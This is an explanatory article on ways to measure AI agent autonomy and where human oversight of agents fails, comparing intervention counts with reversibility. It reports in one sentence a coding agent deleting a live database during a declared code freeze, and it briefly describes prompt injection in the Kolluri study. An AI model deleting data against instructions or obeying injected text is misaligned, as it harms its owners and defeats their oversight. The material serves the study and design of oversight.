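# Measuring AI agent autonomy: how often humans intervene, or whether actions can be undone

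## What autonomy and oversight failure mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, acting on files, accounts or other systems. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, usually under some human supervision. An agent's autonomy is roughly how far it acts without that supervision. People who build, test and regulate agents measure autonomy in at least four ways: how often a person intervenes, how long the agent runs unattended, how much it can do, and whether anyone can undo its actions. These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The choice of measure matters most to the people who oversee agents, because they need one that predicts where oversight will fail.

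Neither "agent" nor "autonomy" has a settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace inconsistent uses of "agent" in computer science back to the 1970s. They also point out that OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, informally treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment rather than a model, because it also depends on the user's habits and the product's design. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define autonomy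 as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. Much of the disagreement over measurement comes from whether autonomy is defined by how people supervise an agent in practice, as in the first definition, or by what the agent is able to do, as in the second.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software around the language model, called the harness, combines the user's typed request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action through a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The cycle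 repeats until the model produces a final message, and control then returns to the user.

Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls between a request and its final message. That message may be a single line reporting that a file now exists, while the real output is whatever the agent changed on the machine. A person who reads only the message sees very little of what happened.

The model produces only text. It affects the world through the harness and the systems around it, where developers place their controls. Permissions are rules about which tool calls may run. In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) describes rules that let the agent read proposed code changes freely but block certain dangerous commands or hold them for review. Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys an agent uses to log in to other systems. An agent can do whatever its credentials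 allow, whether or not the task requires it.

A sandbox is a technical boundary around the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two parts: filesystem isolation, which confines the agent to particular directories, and network isolation, which restricts its outside connections. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person permits or refuses an action.

Sandboxes and approval prompts both limit damage, and a user can set them independently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex manual, separates what the agent can technically do from when it must ask. A user can turn off every prompt and leave the sandbox in place. The cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container and works offline by default, and OpenAI removes any setup secrets before the agent starts work. An agent with these settings may never ask for approval and still have access to very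 little.

The reviewer does not have to be human, either. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions default to a mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Codex offers a similar option. A count of human involvement excludes these automated reviews, although they may well catch harmful actions.

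### Kinds of intervention, and where the person stands

An intervention is any human act that permits, redirects, stops or corrects an agent. A person may approve or refuse an action at a prompt, answer the agent's question, interrupt its work, take over a step by hand, or roll back files or systems to an earlier state. Approval is the only one of these that leaves the agent's planned action unchanged. The agent pauses for an approval, refusal or answer, so these require only that someone is at the keyboard, while interrupting requires that someone is watching.

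For that reason, some researchers would not count routine approval as intervention. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats intervention as a temporary exception to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. For example, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it until a group of small children has passed, or take the wheel when it is about to roll over the soft ground around a tree. Herrmann argues that if users had to step in like this routinely, they would do better to replace or reconfigure the system.

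Users also interrupt agents for different reasons, some of which don't suggest a problem. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Users can't always roll back an agent's changes. Claude Code saves the state of the user's code before each new request, and the user can return to a saved point. This covers edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also misses most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts.

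A separate set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the process produces no output until a person contributes. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override its actions. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the agent runs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the operator prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses become training data. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop as confidence grows.

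*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, argues against ranking these arrangements by safety with "in the loop" at the top. It treats a person who must approve every output as an approval step in the process, which provides no oversight if approval becomes routine, and it reserves the term "oversight" for what a person does "on the loop". This perhaps goes too far, since a reviewer who reads each prompt and refuses the bad ones is providing some oversight, but the warning about routine approval is harder to dismiss. A person's position also determines what they can see. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command.

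### Four steps of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For an agent that acts on live systems, it helps to divide oversight into four steps: noticing that an action is harmful or soon will be, deciding that it warrants intervention, stopping it in time, and repairing the damage if it has already taken effect.

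An oversight failure happens when the people responsible do not notice, stop or repair a harmful action in time. A breakdown at any step is enough.

People can miss an agent's errors even while checking its work. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed similar across tasks although their success at finding defects varied substantially, so they had little sense of when they were missing something.

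Reviewers decide less carefully as approval prompts accumulate, a decline known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Refusals are therefore rare, but this does not prove carelessness, since most of the actions may deserve approval.

Stopping a failure in time depends partly on speed. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene. The last step, repair, depends on the action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that familiar tools such as emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, particularly those that take consequential and irreversible actions.

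The consequences of an oversight failure depend on the step where it happens. If a user fails to stop an agent from overwriting a file, oversight has failed at the third step, but restoring the file may take only a few minutes if an earlier copy exists. Repair can make up for late discovery as long as a copy remains. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved file states about 30 days after the last save, so a user who notices the damage in the sixth week needs another backup.

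Intervention counts provide evidence about the first three steps. A refusal or an interruption shows that someone noticed, decided and acted, and an approval shows at least that someone had the opportunity to do so. These counts don't indicate whether anyone could repair the damage if that person got it wrong. Reversibility is relevant to the fourth step, but an action can be reversible even if nobody is watching. Rolling back an action involves both measures, since it is a human intervention that works only if the earlier state still exists.

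European law requires provisions for both human intervention and reversal. Mitchell and colleagues' list of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems includes the ability to monitor, interpret, intervene, override, disregard and reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that agents performing irreversible actions need confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, and undo functions where technically feasible.

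### Four measures and two invented agents

Autonomy can be measured in four ways. Intervention rate is the number of interventions per task, step or hour. Unattended run time is how long, in clock time, an agent works without human input. Action space is everything an agent can do with the tools, permissions and credentials available to it. Reversibility is whether someone with the authority to undo an action can fully restore the state that existed before it.

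Two hypothetical agents show how far these measures can diverge. Agent A makes 400 tool calls in an eight-hour day and raises 80 approval prompts. Its user approves 78 and refuses 2. The longest stretch without human input is 12 minutes. Agent A has a credential that lets it delete a business's live production database and its backups. One of its 400 calls can't be undone.

Agent B also makes 400 tool calls in an eight-hour day. It raises no prompts, a person interrupts it once, and its longest unattended stretch is 6 hours. It works on a copy of the data in a sealed container with no outward network connection. The container's software takes a snapshot (a complete saved state) every 10 minutes.

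| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 80 interventions in 400 tool calls | 1 intervention in 400 tool calls | B |
| Unattended run time (longest stretch) | 12 minutes | 6 hours | B |
| Action space | Production database and its backups | A copy in a sealed container | A |
| Reversibility | One irreversible call | A snapshot every 10 minutes | A |

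In the last row, the agent whose actions are less reversible counts as more autonomous, on the reasoning that nobody can overrule its choices afterwards. The result in the first row depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. If approvals are excluded, Agent A's 80 interventions fall to 2 refusals and Agent B has 1 interruption, so the large gap nearly disappears.

Agent A's figures are invented but plausible. Its user approves 97.5% of prompts, a little above the 93% that Anthropic reports. One in 400 of its calls, or 0.25%, is irreversible. Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents.

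Suppose that each agent issues a command to delete its database. Agent A runs 320 of the day's 400 calls without a prompt, so a person may never see the command. If a prompt does appear, the outcome depends on how carefully the user reads what might be the sixtieth prompt of the day, and if the command also deletes the backups, a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. With Agent B, hours might pass before anyone noticed, but the command would delete only a copy, which a person could restore from a snapshot taken no more than ten minutes before the deletion. That protection covers only what happens inside the container. Once somebody moves Agent B's finished work into the live system, any defect that nobody noticed during those six hours will be in the live system too.

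## The case for measuring human intervention and unattended time

Many engineers and researchers define autonomy as operating without human involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is straightforward to measure by counting how often people intervene and timing how long the agent works in between. By this measure, an agent that needs a person every six minutes is less autonomous than one that needs a person twice a week, however powerful the first agent's tools are. Engineers applied this idea to undersea robots in the 1970s, and California counted human takeovers of self-driving cars for more than a decade before dropping the count in 2026.

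### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, ordered by how much the person still decides. At level 1, the person does all the planning and hands the computer a finished job to carry out. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists options, recommends one or selects one, but only the person can act on it. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job. It reports afterwards in every case at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides the person should know at level 9. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job.

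An agent that waits at an approval prompt is working at level 5. The top four levels are hard to convert into a count of interventions, because nobody intervenes at any of them. Levels 7 and 9 differ in whether a person finds out what happened, which matters a great deal for oversight, but the intervention rate would be zero at both.

Robotics researchers later developed neglect tolerance, which is better suited to counting. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses the term for how a robot's effectiveness declines while its operator attends to something else. Neglect time is how long the robot stays above an acceptable level of performance, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Interaction time divided by the sum of the two gives the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up. The inverse of that share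 is the fan-out, the number of such robots one person could run at once.

Agent A raises 80 approval prompts in an eight-hour day, so it needs a person every 6 minutes on average. If the user spends 30 seconds on each prompt, the agent takes up one-twelfth of the user's attention. Its fan-out is therefore 12, meaning that one person could in theory supervise 12 copies of Agent A. Those copies would raise 960 prompts a day, and answering them would take up the person's entire eight hours.

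The analogy with robots is imperfect. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its work suffers, whereas an AI agent's logs record how long people actually left it alone. Those intervals end when a rule triggers a prompt or the user happens to look, whether or not the work had started to go wrong.

California tried counting interventions on a large scale. From 2014 the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology or because safety required the driver to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published figures for more than 9 million test miles in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than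 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The figures exclude simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and commercial service under a deployment permit.

The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will probably record fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in central San Francisco. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more than one that tells them to wait, even though the first company is more careful.

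In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules, the DMV concluded that disengagement reporting had not provided meaningful safety insights, and noted that the reports had included precautionary and routine takeovers. The legal definition was narrower and covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. This mismatch suggests that the line between necessary and cautious takeovers was never firm in practice. Commenters on the draft rules also wanted a change because they considered reporting routine deactivations burdensome.

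California adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing some of them in. When a test driver takes over, the company now has to report it only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other measures, including immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. According to *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, in Transport Topics, a December 2025 draft would require companies to report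 system failures monthly during driverless testing and quarterly once in deployment.

California therefore still counts some human takeovers, but only those with a particular cause. Hard braking requires no human involvement, so the state can also measure it in driverless cars. A count of driver takeovers in those cars would be zero however badly they drove. Intervention counts for AI agents have the same weakness, since they yield the least data where autonomy is highest.

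### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Roboticists commonly define autonomy as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts this definition to AI agents, defining an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. On this account, developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user.

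| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and the user gives feedback but may have no way to take control directly |
| 4 | Approver | The user has to respond only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve |
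| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions, and the user can read its activity logs but not change its course |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user might do the data analysis and leave the agent to read and summarize reports. At level 3 the agent carries out the plan while the user comments on its findings. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at each level, and so the same abilities, which means a capability benchmark would not distinguish the levels. Feng and colleagues therefore want separate evaluations of autonomy, in which a user works with the agent on the test tasks. They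 also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers how an agent behaves.

The "user" in this framework may be another AI agent. An agent that has to consult another agent at every step has low autonomy by this definition, even though no person is involved. A measure of human oversight must exclude these consultations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a shorter scale with four degrees of "action autonomy", which Lassiter and Bent reproduce in their survey. With no action autonomy, the system makes recommendations and only a person can act on them. With low action autonomy, a human is in the loop and approves each action. With medium action autonomy the human is on the loop, and with high action autonomy the human is out of the loop.

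The OECD places waiting for approval at its second-lowest degree of autonomy, because the person decides whether each action goes ahead, while Feng and colleagues place the approver at their second-highest level, because the agent turns to its user only when it is stuck. Agent A doesn't fit neatly into either scale, since it waits for approval on a fifth of its tool calls and makes the rest without asking. Even at the same level, one product could need a person ten times a day and another ten times an hour. Counting interventions would reveal that difference and show whether people use a product as its designers intended.

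### Calculating the rate

Lassiter and Bent give two formulas, both from a 2026 survey by Xu. Intervention rate is the share of tasks with at least one intervention. Interventions per step is the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps, across all tasks. In both, interventions include manual approvals, rollbacks and other corrective measures.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents for chemistry research, proposes dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions. A mandatory gate is an intervention that the ordinary workflow needs in order to continue, such as a required check of a laboratory protocol before a robot runs it. Monitoring, emergency stops, inspecting the results later and setting initial constraints do not count if the agent could have continued without them.

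This comparison of Agents A and B on all these measures assumes that each agent's 400 calls, or steps, make up 20 tasks of equal length, and that Agent A's prompts are spread evenly among them. It also assumes that each agent makes 100 consequential decisions in the day, and that Agent A's prompts cover 80 of them.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with an intervention | 20/20 = 1.00 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 20 times as high |
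| Interventions per step, all kinds | 80/400 = 0.20 | 1/400 = 0.0025 | 80 times as high |
| Interventions per step, refusals and interruptions only | 2/400 = 0.005 | 1/400 = 0.0025 | Twice as high |
| Mandatory gates per consequential decision | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0/100 = 0 | No ratio, since B has none |

The per-step result depends on what counts as an intervention. Leaving out approvals shrinks the gap from a factor of 80 to a factor of two, and the smaller gap is based on three events in total, so it could easily be chance.

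The other measures also depend on definitions. If each agent's whole day counted as one task, both agents would score 1.00 on the share of tasks. The score for mandatory gates depends on which decisions count as "consequential". Agent A would score 0.20 instead of 0.80 if every tool call counted, and 1.00 if only the calls that raise a prompt did. A developer who decides which calls need a prompt may well use the same list to define which decisions are consequential, which would guarantee a perfect score.

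The same name can refer to different measures. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, defines "human intervention rate" as the share of all steps in an interaction that people contribute. If each answer to a prompt counts as one human step, Agent A's rate is 80 out of 480, or 0.17. This rate falls further below the number of interventions per agent step as people contribute a larger share of the steps. For example, when a person and an agent take turns, the *HAS-Bench* rate is 0.5, but there is 1 intervention per agent step.

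### Unattended run time

Dividing the number of interventions by hours instead of steps gives an hourly rate, and the inverse of that rate is a duration. Agent A's 80 interventions in eight hours come to 10 an hour, or a mean interval of 6 minutes. Over a long record, the hourly rate and the mean interval therefore contain the same information, but over a short record the mean interval can differ from the inverse of the rate. The inverse of Agent B's rate is 8 hours, but its one interruption split the day into stretches of 6 hours and 2 hours, which have a mean of 4 hours.

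Recording the length of each interval also shows how much the intervals vary, which a rate does not show. Suppose an agent completes 100 unattended runs, 99 lasting one minute and one lasting six hours. The median run is one minute and the mean is about 4.6 minutes, but the six-hour run accounts for 360 of the 459 unattended minutes, or 78%. If a harmful action is equally likely at any moment, it will probably happen during that run.

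Long runs also account for most of the delay before anyone notices a harmful action. If the action happens at a random moment and nobody notices until the run ends, the average delay is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by twice the sum of the run lengths. For these 100 runs, the average delay is about 141 minutes, although the median run lasts one minute. For Agent B's two stretches, it is 2.5 hours. A useful report on run time therefore has to cover the longest runs, as Anthropic's usage study does, and not just the median.

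Clock time is a rough guide to how much an agent does. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter run and so appears less autonomous. If an agent starts ten subagents that work in parallel for an hour, the clock records one hour of what may be ten hours of unsupervised activity. Time spent waiting for approval should not count. Otherwise, an agent that stops for approval at midnight and gets an answer at 8 a.m. would appear to have worked through the night.

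Unattended run time is easy to confuse with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and AI models, and times the people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software.

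The 27 hours are how long a skilled person would need, and a model may finish much sooner. The time horizon measures the model's ability, not how long people leave it unattended. A model with a 27-hour time horizon runs unattended for only minutes if its user insists on approving every command. A simple agent that sorts incoming email might run unattended for weeks, although none of its tasks would take a person more than a minute. It also isn't safe to leave a model unchecked on tasks as long as its time horizon, since it fails at them half the time. The two measures are still related, because people have more reason to leave an agent alone for hours if it can complete long tasks.

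### Fewer approvals at the same level of security

A falling intervention rate is good only if safety doesn't fall with it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) addressed this by fixing a security standard and counting how many approvals an agent needs to meet it. Their standard concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

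Their defense, information-flow control, attaches labels to data. Text from a source that an attacker could have tampered with is labeled untrusted, and so is anything derived from it. Once the planning model reads untrusted text, its later decisions are also untrusted. The agent may act without asking in two cases: when it decided on a consequential action before reading anything untrusted, and when it is sending data to recipients who all already have permission to read it. Any other consequential action needs a person's approval.

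Kolluri and colleagues define two measures of autonomy. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of tool calls that do not comply with the policy, across all the tasks the agent completes. Task completion with at most k interventions (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k such calls each. For example, an agent might attempt 20 tasks and complete 10: six with no such calls, three with one call each, and one with five. Its load is 8. Its TCR@0, the share of tasks completed with no human help, is 30%, its TCR@1 is 45% and its TCR@5 is 50%. With no limit on k, TCR@k is the ordinary completion rate. Earlier studies had compared TCR@0 for defended agents with the unlimited rate for undefended ones, which exaggerated how much the defenses reduced task completion.

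The experiments compared several agents. A basic agent needed approval for every consequential action. Another used labels and policy checks to skip approvals the policy didn't require. An existing system, FIDES, went further by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The team's own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. Its instructions include the policy, so it can plan around the restrictions, and it can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

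The first test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the basic agent needed 48.2 approvals per run, averaged over five runs. Labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4 with no loss in task completion, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. The basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

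The second test was WASP, in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain injected instructions. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack against it succeeded. The basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site. These tasks suit the method unusually well because an agent can complete them without reading any untrusted text.

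Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed a person's approval and assumed approval instead of asking anyone, so the load measures demand for human attention, not how people respond. It also excludes failed tasks, in most of which the agent repeatedly attempted actions that broke the policy. A real user would have had to deal with some of the resulting prompts before giving up. Because only successes count, an agent could lower its load by completing fewer tasks, which is a good reason to report TCR@k alongside it.

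Replacing ten approvals with one endorsement reduces the number of human interventions by nine, but a single mistaken endorsement then permits all ten actions. The policy also protects only against prompt injection. An agent that misunderstands its instructions can still take a wrong action that complies with every rule, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can replace human approval for security but not in general.

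Even with these limits, the study offers good support for counting interventions. The approvals disappeared because the policy ruled out a specific kind of attack, not because users stopped paying attention. When two agents meet the same security standard, the one that needs fewer approvals is more autonomous in a sense most people would welcome.

### What a low rate can mean

The main advantage of counting interventions is that it is easy. The harness handles every prompt, reply and interruption, so a developer can compute a rate from its logs without running a special test or imagining everything the agent might do with its credentials. This costs much less than METR's method, which involves timing skilled people on long tasks. A company can also repeat the count every month and follow the trend.

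The trend is meaningful only if the product and the definition stay the same. When a developer makes an automated reviewer the default, as Anthropic has done in Claude Code, the number of human approvals can drop suddenly, even though the agent is no more competent and its users are just as attentive as before.

The most serious objection to the measure is that a low intervention rate has several possible causes. The agent may be competent and rarely need correcting, the user may trust it and check only occasionally, or the user may have neglected the job, perhaps because of approval fatigue. A similar ambiguity arises when a model decides whether to involve a person. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a guard model checked a research agent's work and referred cases to a person when its confidence was low. Depending on the model, it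 referred between 5.4% and 11.4% of 828 examples. GPT-4o referred fewer cases than o4-mini, which the researchers note could reflect either better judgment or overconfidence.

A low intervention rate can hide many harmful actions. If a person intervenes only when an action is harmful, the number of interventions equals the number of harmful actions multiplied by the share the person catches. Agent B's single interruption in 400 tool calls could therefore mean that it took one harmful action, which the person caught, or that it took many and the person missed all but one.

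| Situation | Harmful actions | Share caught | Interventions | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent agent, attentive user | 1 | All | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker agent, trusting user | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Poor agent, neglectful user | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 19 |

Defenders of the measure can reply that companies can record why people intervene as well as how often. California's new rules call for reports of takeovers made in response to a system failure, and Anthropic has classified the reasons why users interrupt Claude Code. There is some evidence that such categories are reliable. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a human annotator and an automated overseer independently reviewed the same agent runs. In the 30 cases where both would have intervened, they chose the same type 28 times.

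Recorded reasons are more useful for explaining a high intervention rate than a low one. They can separate corrections from routine approvals, or from interruptions by users who already had what they needed, but they exist only when somebody intervened. In all three situations in the table, the log would contain the same single entry, showing that the user had stopped a harmful action.

Telling the situations apart requires examining the actions that nobody stopped. Suppose a careful reviewer checks a random 100 of the other 399 tool calls. The sample would contain about five of the 19 missed actions in the case of the neglectful user, and none in the case of the competent agent. This audit would make a low intervention rate much easier to interpret, but it takes time and skilled reviewers, and avoiding those requirements was much of the appeal of counting interventions.

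## The case for measuring whether actions can be undone

An audit finds harmful actions after they have happened, so its value depends on whether anyone can still undo them. This suggests measuring an agent's autonomy by whether its actions can be undone. An owner who limits an agent to reversible actions has given it very little power, even if nobody checks its work for a week, because the owner can restore everything it changed. Allowing the agent a single irreversible action gives it more power, even if it asks permission all day. On this measure, Agent A is more autonomous than Agent B.

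When actions can be undone, people don't have to catch every mistake before it takes effect. Most work on agent safety tries to detect a bad action in time to prevent harm. The blogger miclchen argues in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that undo complements detection by making actions "not matter until they've been reviewed". Programmers who use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, already work this way, since they can reverse almost anything until they share it.

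### Five criteria for letting an agent act alone

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a rule that uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy to give AI systems that write, defend and attack-test software. Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Time-criticality is whether the decision has to be made before a competent person could review it. Verifiability is whether an independent check exists, such as a fixed test. A second AI model counts as an independent check only if measurements show that it doesn't tend to miss the first model's errors. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could shape the information behind the action, or whether the action touches the AI's own training data, weights or safeguards.

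Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". The rule sets the highest level of autonomy an action may have. Level 0, which is below the four levels in the table, means a person does the work.

| Highest level | What the agent may do | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: full autonomy | Act, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low adversarial exposure | Removing duplicate security alerts |
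| 3: bounded autonomy | Act within limits that a person set in advance, while a person can halt it and later audits a sample | Too urgent for human review, and either highly reversible or highly verifiable; or only one condition short of level 4 | Blocking a suspicious source of traffic, with a block that expires automatically |
| 2: approved autonomy | Act after a person approves | High consequence or low reversibility, with time for an informed review | Merging code that controls logins |
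| 1: advisory | Propose an action for a person to take | Low verifiability, with high consequence or high adversarial exposure | Interpreting odd behavior in an industrial control system |

Some decisions stay with people whatever the scores, including changes to the agent's limits, retraining a model and switching off a safeguard.

In this scheme, an agent may disconnect a live server from the network at level 3 if the organization has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise the agent needs approval. The model and the command are the same in both cases, so the need for approval depends on whether the action can be undone. Ghanem also cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. The instruction not to change anything did not prevent the deletion, but a snapshot made it possible to recover the data.

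The rule depends less on reversibility than Ghanem's description suggests. At level 3, a strong check can substitute for the ability to undo an action, so an urgent, irreversible action could go ahead without approval. Yet Ghanem elsewhere describes reversibility, within a time the organization can tolerate, as the defining property of the actions that an agent may take at speed. Ghanem argues for this ranking of the criteria but reports no new experiment to support it, and leaves each organization to decide what counts as "high" or "low".

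Reversibility can also guide how closely to watch an agent. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, covers automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts and halt it or alert a person when something looks wrong. Such monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned system may send people too many alerts. The report recommends scaling monitoring to the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning abilities such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. It lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible, and work in a sandbox as reversible. Under this approach, Agent A's access to the live database would justify much closer monitoring than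 anything Agent B does inside its container.

### From actions that change nothing to irreversible ones

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes of reversibility. A simple division into reversible and irreversible would put a delivered email in the same class as a destroyed archive. The paper's theory concerns users who change their minds while an agent is working, but it also applies to mistakes, since in both cases the agent has done something the user does not want.

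| Class | Definition | Example | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible (R) | Another action exactly restores the earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it | The cost of the reverse action, usually small |
| Compensable (K) | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then canceling it for a fee | A cost that nobody can avoid |
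| Irreversible (X) | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data that has no backup | No full remedy at any acceptable price |

"Idempotent" has an unusual meaning here. Programmers normally use it for an action that has the same result whether it runs once or many times. Switching on a setting is idempotent in that sense, but because it changes something, Zhai and colleagues class it as reversible instead.

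They conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, any remedy involves some loss, and once it has taken an irreversible one, the user can't get everything they want. A better model doesn't help at that point, because it can't recall a delivered email either. Reducing these losses requires changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function, or postponing the irreversible steps.

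To summarize a whole task T, Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in classes I and R) ÷ (number of available tools)

Suppose a company gives an agent eight tools for closing customer accounts. It can look up a customer and read invoices (both class I). It can save a draft letter, mark an account as closed and move files to an archive folder (all R). It can email the customer or book a courier to collect equipment, with a fee for cancellation (both K). It can also permanently erase the customer's record, which has no backup (X). Five of the eight tools are in classes I and R, so ρ(T) is 5/8, or 0.625.

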